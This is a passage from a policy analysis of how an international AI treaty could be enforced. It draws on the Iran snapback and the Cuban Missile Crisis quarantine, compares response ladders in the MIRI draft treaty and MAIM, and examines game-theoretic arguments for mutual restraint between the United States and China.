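The snapback did not bring Iran back into compliance either. The 2015 resolution noted Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honoring its commitments. Iran told the UN in October 2025 that it would no longer carry out its remaining commitments, Iran International reported. Iran said this was because the resolution had expired, and it had been exceeding the limits for years, so the snapback may have changed little. But it clearly did not reopen the sites that Iran had closed to inspectors three months earlier.

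An AI treaty could avoid part of this failure by naming the monitors, their chair and their budget before any dispute begins. Liberia suggested a similar remedy in June 2026, when it asked for UN staff to take over the reporting while the Council remained divided.

### The case for deciding in advance

Deciding on penalties in advance speeds up the response, but its effect on deterrence may matter more. In the earlier example from inspection games, a state complied only if it had at least a 67% chance of being caught. If inspectors detect 90% of violations but a council punishes only half of those, the chance of being punished is 45%, and the state cheats. To deter it, the council would have to punish at least 74% of detected violations. With an automatic penalty, the chance of being punished rises to 90%.

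Automatic triggers also stop the accused state and its allies from blocking a response. This matters most when they have permanent seats on the council, as the United States and China probably would under an AI treaty. A response required by a rule is also less provocative than one a rival chose. For example, an inspection that any site would face after the same reading need not look like an accusation.

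### Errors, provocation and bargaining

An automatic rule acts on a false alarm as quickly as on a real violation. The table shows an automatic response in the earlier example of one violator among 1,000 sites, with the same alarm rates and the same gains and losses from strikes and inspections.

| What triggers the response | Chance of catching the violator | Innocent sites affected | Net benefit of inspecting | Net benefit of striking |
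|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90% | 50 | −0.05 | −48 |
| Two alarms with the same cause | 86% | 30 | 0.13 | −28 |
| Two independent alarms | 81% | 2.5 | 0.38 | −0.9 |
| Three independent alarms | 73% | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.3 |

Two alarms justify an inspection even if both have the same cause, such as heat from a paper mill. Whether they justify a strike depends on whether they are independent, and counting alarms does not show whether they are. The figures also leave out the risk of war, and including it would strengthen the case against an automatic strike.

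Other states can exploit a known trigger too. A government that wanted to set two rivals against each other could put chips in a warehouse and leave evidence that leads to it. An inspection in response would waste a few days, but sabotage might start a war. A state could also demand inspections to spy on a competitor. The Chemical Weapons Convention discourages this by requiring the accuser to explain its concern, and the Executive Council can consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request.

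Automatic rules limit bargaining but can still leave some room for it. The E3 could have withdrawn their notice within the 30 days, and they offered to extend the deal if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to the IAEA and dealt with their concerns about its uranium. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA on 9 September, but according to the E3 (2025), it still did not let inspectors back into its nuclear sites or account for the uranium. The two sides did not reach a deal before the waiting period ended.

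Bargaining became harder after the sanctions were restored. Lifting them would require a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so Iran could not be sure that complying would bring relief. A measure that starts automatically but needs a vote to end is much harder to reverse than it looks. An AI treaty should give such measures an end date or let them lapse once inspectors report that the problem is resolved.

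### Which responses suit automatic rules

A request for information can safely be automatic, since it does almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong. Inspections can be nearly automatic. Two signs of different kinds could trigger one, and a large majority would have 12 hours to stop an abusive request.

A missed deadline is the best trigger for temporary restrictions, such as a pause in computing or the automatic lapse of chip licences. If a state has two days to admit inspectors, for example, everyone can see whether it has done so, and an outsider cannot easily fake a missed deadline. An innocent state can end the restriction by letting the inspectors in. Some innocent states will still refuse in order to protect military secrets, and restricting them is tolerable only if it does little lasting harm.

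Broad economic sanctions do more damage and take longer to work, so a default-action rule with time for talks suits them better than an instant penalty. The sanctions would need an end date and monitors whom no single state could block.

Sabotage and force should require approval by people who have examined the evidence. Even under a launch-on-warning policy, a president must order the launch. An approval rule will sometimes block a justified attack, and a frightened government may then attack on its own. Its leaders would have more reason to wait for the vote if an automatic restriction had already stopped the suspected training run.

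## The naval quarantine in the Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy wanted them removed, and instead of attacking, he began with a limited naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. He secretly taped many of the meetings where he and his advisers, a group later known as ExComm, compared the blockade with the alternatives, so historians know unusually well how he chose it.

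| Date (1962) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | An American U-2 spy plane photographs the missile sites |
| 16 October | Kennedy and his advisers meet for the first time |
| 20 October | Kennedy decides to start with a blockade |
| 22 October | He announces the quarantine on television |
| 24 October | The quarantine takes effect |
| 28 October | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agrees to remove the missiles |

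The quarantine took effect ten days after the first photographs of the missile sites. Detection had been slower, because bad weather and fear of Soviet air-defence missiles had left a gap in U-2 coverage from late August, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962).

### When the missiles would be ready

On the evening of 16 October, Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, told Kennedy that the missiles could be "fully operational within two weeks", though one might be ready much sooner (transcript in Naftali and Zelikow, eds., *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*). Within days, the CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) concluded that the Soviets could already fire at least 16 missiles within 18 hours of an order. By 20 October, analysts thought an emergency launch of some missiles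 might take only about eight hours (State Department, *Supplement 1 to Joint Evaluation*, 1962). They also estimated when each site would be fully ready, meaning able to fire a full salvo and then reload.

| Sites | Range of missiles | Full readiness expected |
|---|---|---|
| San Cristóbal 1 | About 1,900 km | Possibly already |
| San Cristóbal 2 | About 1,900 km | 25 October |
| Sagua la Grande (two sites) | About 1,900 km | 1 November |
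| Guanajay | About 4,100 km | 1–15 December |

Kennedy therefore faced several deadlines, and the first may have passed before he chose a response. This mattered because on 16 October the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had insisted that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational. He warned that some might otherwise be launched during the attack, according to the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996). Four days later the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asked whether the United States dared to attack operational missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that leaving them in place was riskier. By then McNamara favoured a blockade, but the Chiefs still wanted to strike.

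### The options

Kennedy had publicly warned in September that he would not accept such missiles, and when the warning failed to deter the Soviet Union, it limited his choices. He thought that doing nothing now would increase the danger, and he said he should have declared the month before that "we don't care". There was a case for doing very little. McNamara's personal view was that the missiles did not change the strategic balance at all, though the Chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy remarked that the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States without them.

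Rusk suggested a private message to Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, urging him to break with Moscow. This kind of diplomacy would be easy to try, but McNamara doubted it would succeed. He also thought it would almost rule out force later, because the Soviets could use the time to get their weapons ready.

At first Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites. "We're certainly going to do number one", he said on 16 October, meaning a strike on the missiles alone. The air force could carry it out with 24 hours' notice. The Joint Chiefs wanted a much larger attack that included airfields and air defences, with perhaps 700 to 1,000 flights a day for five days. An invasion could follow, with 90,000 to more than 150,000 troops. Invading was the only way to be certain of finding every missile, but it was also the option most likely to lead to a wider war.

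Supporters of a strike argued that it would remove the missiles quickly and that the chance would soon be gone. Taylor said on 19 October that it was "now or never", according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). That morning General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy that a blockade would give the Soviets time to hide their missiles in the woods. He called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, note that the missiles were far too large to move into dense woods with all their equipment. American officials took several more days to realise this, so part of the pressure to strike immediately came from a mistake.

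McNamara estimated that a strike would destroy two thirds of the missiles at best, so if 16 were ready, at least five would survive. He also expected a strike to kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared an attack without warning to Pearl Harbor. The president worried most about Berlin, where Soviet forces surrounded Western ones. If the Soviets seized the city in response, he thought his only option would be to use nuclear weapons. LeMay doubted that they would respond this way, because he thought they had backed down whenever the United States stood firm.

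A blockade would avoid a surprise attack and cause less trouble with allies, but McNamara admitted that it would be slow and might look weak. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, objected that it would leave the missiles where they were. Rusk valued the pause it would create, in which both sides could look for a way out before one action led to another.

The argument shifted on the afternoon of 19 October, when McNamara and other defence officials accepted that an air strike could still follow if the blockade failed. This meant the United States would give up much less by waiting. Robert Kennedy then firmly favoured a blockade as the first step, and others proposed giving the Soviets 72 hours before bombing.

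The president reached the same conclusion on 20 October, after four days of argument. If he had been forced to act on the first day, he might well have ordered the strike. McNamara had expected the news to leak within about a week, but it stayed secret long enough for this debate. The Soviets did not know the Americans had found the missiles, so they had no new reason to hurry.

### A blockade under another name

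The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rx Naval Quarantine* explains that under international law, only a state at war may blockade another country. Rusk preferred the word "quarantine" because it sounded less like an act of war. A government lawyer, Leonard Meeker, had already used "defensive quarantine" at the meeting on 19 October.

Calling the blockade a "quarantine" did not settle the legal problem. The UN Charter restricts the use of force, and the Soviet Union could veto any resolution in the Security Council. The United States turned instead to the Organization of American States (OAS), which had excluded Cuba's government that January and in which the Soviet Union had no vote. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), an unsigned memorandum, suggested acting first and seeking OAS approval immediately afterwards. It argued that this approach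 was easier to defend for a blockade than for an attack, because the United States could lift a blockade if the vote failed.

Robert Kennedy feared that losing the vote would put his brother in an impossible position. American diplomats had expected 14 votes at once and perhaps 17 to 19 within a day. The resolution passed on 23 October by 19 votes to none, with Uruguay abstaining because its delegate had no instructions. Its text, which Mora (1962) sent to the UN in *Letter Dated 23 October 1962 from the Secretary-General*, called for the removal of the missiles and recommended measures that could include armed force. Mexico, Brazil and Bolivia abstained on the part about force, according to a Mexican telegram in the Wilson Center archive (1962), so support for force was weaker than the total suggests.

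The president's proclamation, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (Kennedy, 1962), banned only missiles, bombers, their weapons and supporting equipment. American ships could stop a vessel, ask about its cargo and search it. If they suspected it carried banned weapons, they were to send it to another destination of its choice wherever possible, and seize it only if it refused. They could use force only in self-defence or after a ship had disobeyed instructions, and then no more than necessary.

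These rules gave Soviet captains several chances to avoid a fight. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had recommended at least 24 hours between the announcement and enforcement so that new orders could reach them, and the actual gap was about 39 hours. Kennedy also left fuel off the list of banned goods for the time being. Rusk argued that banning it would make the Americans seem to be trying to overthrow Castro, when their stated aim was to remove the missiles. Kennedy could still ban fuel later as a further step short of bombing.

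### What the quarantine could not do

The quarantine stopped new weapons from arriving. By 25 October apparently only tankers were still heading for Cuba, and the Americans let one, the *Bucharest*, continue after it identified its cargo as fuel (Hilsman, 1962, *Soviets Continue to Seek Abandonment of Quarantine While Missiles Stay*). None of the longer-range missiles meant for Guanajay reached the island. The Soviet decision to turn ships around also suggested that Khrushchev wanted to avoid a clash at sea.

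But work to ready the missiles already in Cuba continued, and on 27 October analysts believed that all 24 medium-range launchers were fully operational (the State Department's *Supplement 9 to Joint Evaluation* (1962)). Carter's estimate of two weeks had been about right. The quarantine had given Kennedy time to negotiate, but he still needed another way to get the missiles out.

### The accidents of 27 October

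On 27 October a Soviet air-defence crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had planned since 23 October to bomb the responsible site if this happened, but he held back the attack. Historians later learned that local Soviet officers had ordered the shot without Moscow's approval. If the American plan had been carried out automatically, the United States would have attacked Soviet troops over something Khrushchev had not ordered.

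Another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, lost its way and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, as Scott Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety*. The flight had nothing to do with Cuba, but Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

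The third incident grew out of the quarantine itself. American ships were hunting Soviet submarines near Cuba and dropping practice depth charges to signal them to surface. One submarine, B-59, surfaced on the night of 27 October with its batteries exhausted. American planes flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their cannon, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for his nuclear torpedo, according to former submariners' accounts collected by the National Security Archive.

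A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Captain Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and he calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the torpedo officer. How close Savitsky came to firing is uncertain, because none of the men who later confirmed the order had witnessed the exchange. Arkhipov did witness it, but in his only public account he described a nuclear attack as something that could have happened and did not mention his own part.

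The Americans did not know that B-59 had a nuclear weapon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*. The United States had sent Moscow an explanation of its signals, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch similarly failed to reach Russian radar operators.

### The private ultimatum and the Turkish missiles

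On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (Kennedy, 1962) records that he told Dobrynin Washington needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missile bases, and that otherwise "we would remove them". He denied that this was an ultimatum, though it included a deadline and a threat. If the bases were removed, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba.

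Khrushchev had also demanded the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy's memorandum records a refusal to make any such deal. But *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that the president was willing to withdraw them within four or five months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Dobrynin's version is more convincing because a crossed-out sentence in the American memorandum mentions the same four or five months, and the missiles were gone by the following April. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962) also reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding on 30 October.

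Khrushchev accepted on 28 October and had his reply read over the radio to save time. The threat gave him a reason to act quickly and the concessions made it easier to accept, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the offer on Turkey a "hedged promise" and notes that the documents do not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

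Castro would not admit UN inspectors, so the Americans checked the withdrawal by photographing and counting missiles on departing ships. Kennedy ended the quarantine on 20 November, after Khrushchev had also agreed to remove Soviet bombers. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", so that their leaders would not again depend on slow diplomatic cables. A hotline would have made the bargaining faster during the crisis, but it could not have helped Savitsky, who was out of contact with Moscow.

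### What Washington did not know

On 20 October, CIA director John McCone admitted that he did not know whether any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Warheads had been there since 4 October, and American intelligence did not detect them before they left on 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). McNamara estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, but there were about 43,000.

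The Soviet forces also had roughly 100 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons that could be used against an invasion. According to an intelligence report published by the State Department (1962), analysts had heard about short-range rockets from refugees but had no photographs to confirm it. An air strike might therefore have led to an invasion in which American troops faced nuclear weapons that their commanders did not expect. This would not necessarily have started a nuclear war. Moscow had ordered its commander not to use the weapons without permission, and the officer in charge of the warheads later said that only "madmen" could start such a war. But the events on B-59 show that an order from Moscow might have had little effect once the shooting started.

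The evidence that the missiles existed was nearly perfect, but it did not settle whether to bomb them. Under the earlier threshold, r ÷ (s × q), that decision also depended on the risk that a strike would start a catastrophic war (r), the chance that it would prevent a catastrophe (s), and the chance that the missiles would otherwise cause one (q). If s was two-thirds, matching McNamara's best case, and q was 10%, even certainty that the missiles existed could not justify a strike with r above 7%. If q was 50%, the limit would be 33%. Kennedy and LeMay saw the same photographs but disagreed about q and r. The hidden warheads made r higher than either of them knew.

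### How far the comparison with AI goes

The settlement came 14 days after the first photographs. By then, the smaller of the two chip sites would be about halfway through its run, but the larger would have finished 11 days earlier, so governments that acted as fast as Kennedy's could still be too late.

They would probably also have worse evidence. Analysts recognised the weapons in Cuba by comparing them with missiles photographed in the Soviet Union and with technical data from a spy, Oleg Penkovsky. McNamara spent a day trying to prove that the weapons were not medium-range missiles, and failed. Analysts of Iraq's weapons neglected this kind of test in 2002. A photograph of a data centre may show its size and cooling equipment, but not what the chips are doing.

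The deadline for acting would also be harder to estimate under an AI treaty, because a training run may look the same from outside on its first day and its last. In Cuba, new photographs showed how far construction had advanced at each site, and estimates of when the missiles would be ready still changed a lot within four days.

The quarantine also depended on the United States being able to apply pressure without attacking the missiles. The Soviet Union needed ships to deliver more weapons, those ships had to cross an ocean that the American navy controlled, and they could turn back without a fight. Blocking chip deliveries to a completed site would keep it from growing but would not stop a training run there, just as the quarantine did not stop work on the missiles already in Cuba. To stop the run, treaty enforcers would need to restrict something it still depends on, such as electricity.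 It would also be harder to confirm that the violator had complied, because inspectors could not count copies of a finished model the way the United States counted missiles leaving Cuba by ship.

The near-accidents are probably the part of the crisis most relevant to enforcing an AI treaty. The rules for stopping cargo ships were careful and worked well. The danger came from the two militaries' other operations during the quarantine: hunting submarines, flying over air defences and sending a routine flight too close to Soviet territory. If governments order a suspected AI project to pause, their intelligence agencies may be probing its networks at the same time, and the accused state could easily mistake that for the start of sabotage.

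## Response ladders proposed for AI agreements

People who design AI agreements try to settle the response steps in advance, rather than during a crisis, in a response ladder that runs from mild measures to severe ones. Their proposals differ most in who may move from one rung to the next, and few specify how long that may take.

### The steps in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues divide their ladder among three articles. Under Article XI, a party with a concern about another sends that party a notice and copies the treaty's Executive Council and the head of its technical body. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

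If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to adjudicate and can request a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the council calls for one, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search any people or vehicles that leave. This goes further than the chemical weapons rules, which do not let inspectors search people. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

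If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include hacking an AI project, seizing chips and destroying a data centre. They are a last resort and would normally follow sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

A state that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement immediately, or as soon as security permits. The statement must give the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and promise to stop once those conditions are met. The action must end when the coalition of parties certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the chips have verifiably been surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The attacker may not annex territory or try to change the government. The other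 parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards. Leaving the treaty takes 12 months' notice, and a state that has left can still be a target.

The last two columns of the table are rough judgements.

| Rung | Trigger | Who decides | Time allowed | What it stops | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any concern | Any party | 5 days to answer | Nothing | Very low |
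| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" | The council, by consensus | No limit on the decision; then 24 hours | Removal of equipment, but not the run | Low |
| Extra monitoring or loss of chips | Finding of a violation | The council | No limit | The run, if the state obeys | Low |
| Sanctions | Finding of a violation, or a state's own decision | The council or individual states | No limit | Probably nothing within a month | Low to moderate |
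| Protective Action | "Credible evidence" | Any party | No limit | The run, perhaps within hours | High against a nuclear power |

### A veto on inspections but not on attacks

The council starts with two members, the United States and China. Its "proactive" decisions, which explicitly include challenge inspections, need consensus. If the United States suspected a hidden site in China, it would need China's vote to get an inspection. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council object. They do not define "proactive", but the term probably also covers findings of a violation and calls for sanctions. If so, either country could block every collective response to its own conduct.

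The procedure would work better against a third country that neither member wanted to protect. But consensus would become harder if the council added members, as the draft allows. If each member independently approved 90% of justified inspections, a council of two would unanimously approve 81% of them, a council of five 59%, and a council of ten 35%.

The obvious remedy is to exclude the accused from the vote, which on a council of two would leave the accuser to decide alone. That might be acceptable, since the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other a right to inspect under the START I nuclear treaty, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The annual quota of 20 inspections would limit abuse, and it is generous compared with the three or seven that Khrushchev and Kennedy argued about in 1963. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, a single detection method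 flagged about 51, far too many for the quota, but two independent methods would agree on only about three.

The draft partly compensates for the veto by letting the United States and China each run their own verification, and by requiring the technical body to share all its information with both. If one country refused an inspection, the other would still have some information. But without inspectors inside the building, the accuser would lack the evidence that might clear an innocent site.

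Article XII lets a single party use force without a vote, on "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence or imminently intends to. The draft does not define this standard, and it uses almost the same wording for an inspection. In the earlier examples, the evidence thresholds were far apart, at 2% for an inspection and 33% for an air strike.

A definition elsewhere in the draft makes force easier to justify. Any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed" to aim to create superintelligence. Evidence of a run slightly above 10^24 operations would therefore count as evidence of such an attempt, even though Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expect danger. The rule is practical because the purpose of a secret project would be hard to prove, but it also means that an attacker has to show very little about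 the danger.

States need not try milder measures first in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A hidden training run that could finish within days or weeks is almost always time-sensitive, so states could easily come to use this exception routinely. In the most dangerous case, the harsher measure would then be easier to take than the milder one. An American government that suspected China of hiding a training run would need Chinese consent to inspect a building but could bomb it without anyone's consent.

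The council's review may not restrain a powerful attacker either. If the council decides by consensus, an attacker with a seat on it can block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate covers only attacks that meet the article's conditions, and a state that believes its data centre was destroyed on false evidence is unlikely to agree that the attack met them.

In defence of Article XII, Scher and colleagues say that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They make the possibility of force explicit because they think a clear threat deters better, and because the treaty can then limit how force is used. This is reasonable, since a published list of targets and stopping conditions could help the victim distinguish a raid on one building from the start of a war, although it would also remove the silence that helped Syria avoid retaliating in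 2007. Some gaps are to be expected at this stage, as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, calls itself an illustrative example by people who are not well versed in international law.

The parties could narrow the exception by defining an emergency as a refused inspection combined with evidence from two unrelated sources. This would work only if the accused state couldn't veto the inspection, because it could otherwise block the inspection by vote and never have to refuse it.

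### Timing the ladder at the two hidden sites

If another government noticed a hidden site just as a training run began there and sent a notice at once, a guilty state would probably take the full five days to explain. If the council then called for an inspection immediately, inspectors would enter a day later. The fixed steps would therefore take six days before anyone could confirm a violation, or seven and a half if the five days start only after the 36-hour acknowledgement. Sanctions would begin later still.

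The 10,000-chip site reaches the MIRI draft's ceiling in 2.9 days, so it could complete two runs in the six days the fixed steps take. The 1,000-chip site takes 29 days to reach the ceiling, and the fixed steps would take up about a fifth of that time.

The steps without deadlines determine whether the ladder works in time at the smaller site. If the inspection lasts three and a half days, the most that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and the final measure takes one day to stop the chips, these steps and the six fixed days add up to ten and a half days. The time the council takes to decide would be added to that.

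| Council's total deciding time | Whole procedure | Latest day to notice the 1,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 days | Day 18 |
| 4 days | 14.5 days | Day 14 |
| 10 days | 20.5 days | Day 8 |
| 20 days | 30.5 days | Too late from the start |

If the first sign is equally likely to appear at any time during the run, a council that needs four days would succeed about half the time, and one that needs ten days about 29% of the time. Both figures assume that somebody notices the site before the run ends. A sign during construction would greatly improve the odds.

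Sanctions would be too slow to stop the run. The state would have to obey an order to switch off its chips, or another state would have to disable them.

By the same arithmetic, a site with N chips needs about 28,900 ÷ N days to reach the ceiling. A site with more than about 2,000 chips would reach it in less time than the 14.5-day procedure takes, and one with more than about 4,800 in less than the six fixed days alone. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites find data centres reliably only above about 10,000 chips. The sites that satellites reliably find are therefore too fast for the ladder, and informants and chip records would have to reveal the slower ones.

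A violator could also avoid the long training run by further training an existing model. The draft limits this to 10^23 operations, which the 1,000-chip site would reach in 2.9 days. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained beyond 10^24 operations by mid-2025 and expect many of them to be openly available. The full procedure is too slow for a violator that takes this route, even at the smaller site.

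The draft allows a faster route, because Article X doesn't require an accuser to wait for an explanation before requesting an inspection. If the council agreed within 12 hours of the first sign, inspectors could enter after 36 hours, when the larger site might still have 33 hours to go. That would be barely enough time, and the council would have to be ready to decide overnight.

The draft already lets the head of the technical body tighten the training limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it for longer. A similar power to order inspections would remove the wait for a vote, as long as the accused state could not use its veto to cancel them.

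### Sabotage without a procedure

MAIM has no notices, votes or deadlines. Each state decides for itself when a rival's AI project has become an intolerable bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a response ladder, summarised below with rough estimates of its effects and risks.

| Rung | Examples | Effect on the project | Would the victim notice? | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
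| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking phones | None | Often not | Low |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often, stealing a model | A delay or a worse model | Perhaps not | Low until someone discovers it |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling or a power plant, deleting code | A halt | Yes | Moderate |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | A longer halt | Yes | High |
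| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening other assets | Possibly the end of the programme | Yes | Very high |

These measures could stop the larger site in time if the attacker had prepared. An intelligence agency already inside the site's network might ruin the run within hours. But if the agency had discovered the site only that morning, it would probably have no access, and breaking into computers cut off from the internet could take months. The government might then have no quick option except a missile, which would leave only the top rungs of a five-rung ladder.

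Stealing a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) is an odd item on the list because it does not stop the project, and it gives a second state a copy of a system considered too dangerous for the first to have. This might restore the balance between two rivals, but it would make things worse if the main fear were losing control of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know the ladder in advance so that nobody misreads an attack. They also recommend attacks that leave few traces, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many of them. These aims conflict, because an attack that the victim mistakes for bad luck delays the project without sending a warning. A government that expects sabotage may also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival when its chips fail for ordinary reasons. A state can learn from a published ladder what its rivals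 might do, but not whether they have already started.

### Who would decide under other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* classifies technical measures and doesn't cover penalties, so it isn't a response ladder, but it helps show where a ladder would have measures to use. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. The first two have a last resort that doesn't involve attacking anyone, but there is none for a site that nobody has found. Someone can cut the power to a whole monitored data centre from one point, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

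A comparison of eight existing proposals found that they focus mostly on monitored facilities, where a peaceful shutdown is already possible. Six of the eight include challenge inspections, which could also help with hidden sites. But inspectors need to know where a site is, so every response ladder described here has to wait until someone supplies the location.

Expert bodies might decide more quickly than governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which any AI development above a set amount of computing would face audits of its models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause the development if they judged the risk unacceptable. A pause would be much less provocative than sabotage and would not require a council of rival powers to agree each time. It would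 work only on developers who submitted to the audits, so a hidden site would need a different response.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly also focus on development that outsiders can observe. They argue that governments can constrain it in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. This would strengthen the lower rungs, because an auditor who already knew a company's normal activity could recognise a breach sooner.

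Another approach, outlined in War on the Rocks, is for the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and how it will be punished. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would have to keep records that reveal any tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by the parties would compare some of these records with chip inventories and ask for access if it found signs of a breach. The outline is not meant for direct adoption, and it depends on the cooperation of other states that host chips.

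Agreed punishments can shorten the argument about what to do, which took years in most of the nuclear disputes, but they don't guarantee that states will carry them out. Suppose a violator gains 6 from cheating, and each of ten other states can impose a penalty of 1 while losing 0.3 itself. If all ten take part, the total penalty is 10 and cheating leaves the violator worse off. If five stay out to avoid the loss, the penalty is only 5 and the violator still gains. The agreement could fine each absentee 0.5, which would make taking part the better choice, but someone would then have to collect the fine. That would be especially hard if the violator were the United States or China, because most countries would lose a great deal of trade by punishing either.

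A multi-sovereign extension of MAIM would divide the power to punish between an international organisation and its members. The organisation would control most of the world's advanced computing. It would respond to a minor violation by restricting access to the best AI models, to a more serious one by cutting off all advanced models, and to the worst by taking away computing power. The most severe measures would need the most votes. Separately, a minority of perhaps 30% of the members could remotely shut off a suspect site, and any state with the means could still attack it.

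Requiring more votes for harsher penalties is better than the MIRI draft's arrangement, which requires consensus for the mild step but no agreement for the violent one. Letting a minority of members order a shutdown would also make it very hard for a violator's allies to protect it. With ten members, the violator would need eight votes, including its own, to prevent a shutdown. But the same rule would let any three states shut down a rival's legitimate site, and the last step would still be an attack by one state acting on its own judgement. The scheme also assumes that the leading countries would hand over most of their computing power, much more than the MIRI draft asks of them.

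### Whether fear could take the place of a ladder

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement. They respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. They think political leaders who understood the danger of a race to superintelligence might hold back simply because they feared the war it could cause.

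Their argument starts from the assumptions of people who want to win the race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. If so, rivals would see any project to build it as a threat to their survival and might attack the project. The winner might also lose control of its system, or whoever controlled the system might become too powerful for democracy to survive. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race it might win, and would race only if it expected the other to.

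Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0 and the state that holds back gets 2. With these payoffs, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But in the game they describe in the text, a state should race if its rival does, so the 0 and the 2 are probably swapped.

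If those figures are swapped, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A state would therefore need very little trust in its rival to hold back, and the inspectors wouldn't have to be perfect. However, this result depends heavily on the payoffs.

| Payoffs | Hold back if the chance that the rival does is above |
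|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's, corrected | 11% |
| The same, but a state that races alone gets 9 | 50% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, with the earlier risks of catastrophe | 67% |
| Katzke and Futerman's, but a state that races alone gets 12 | Never |

In the last row, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and fear alone would not stop anyone. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, agree with Katzke and Futerman that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The two papers may be right about what informed governments ought to do, but actual governments may not see the payoffs that way. Katzke and Futerman assume a rational, informed government without arguing that any exists.

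One of their own examples shows how fear of superintelligence can fail to stop a country from building it. Suppose American leaders think that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, with results they consider equally bad. They would go ahead, and would hold back only if inspections or some other assurance brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

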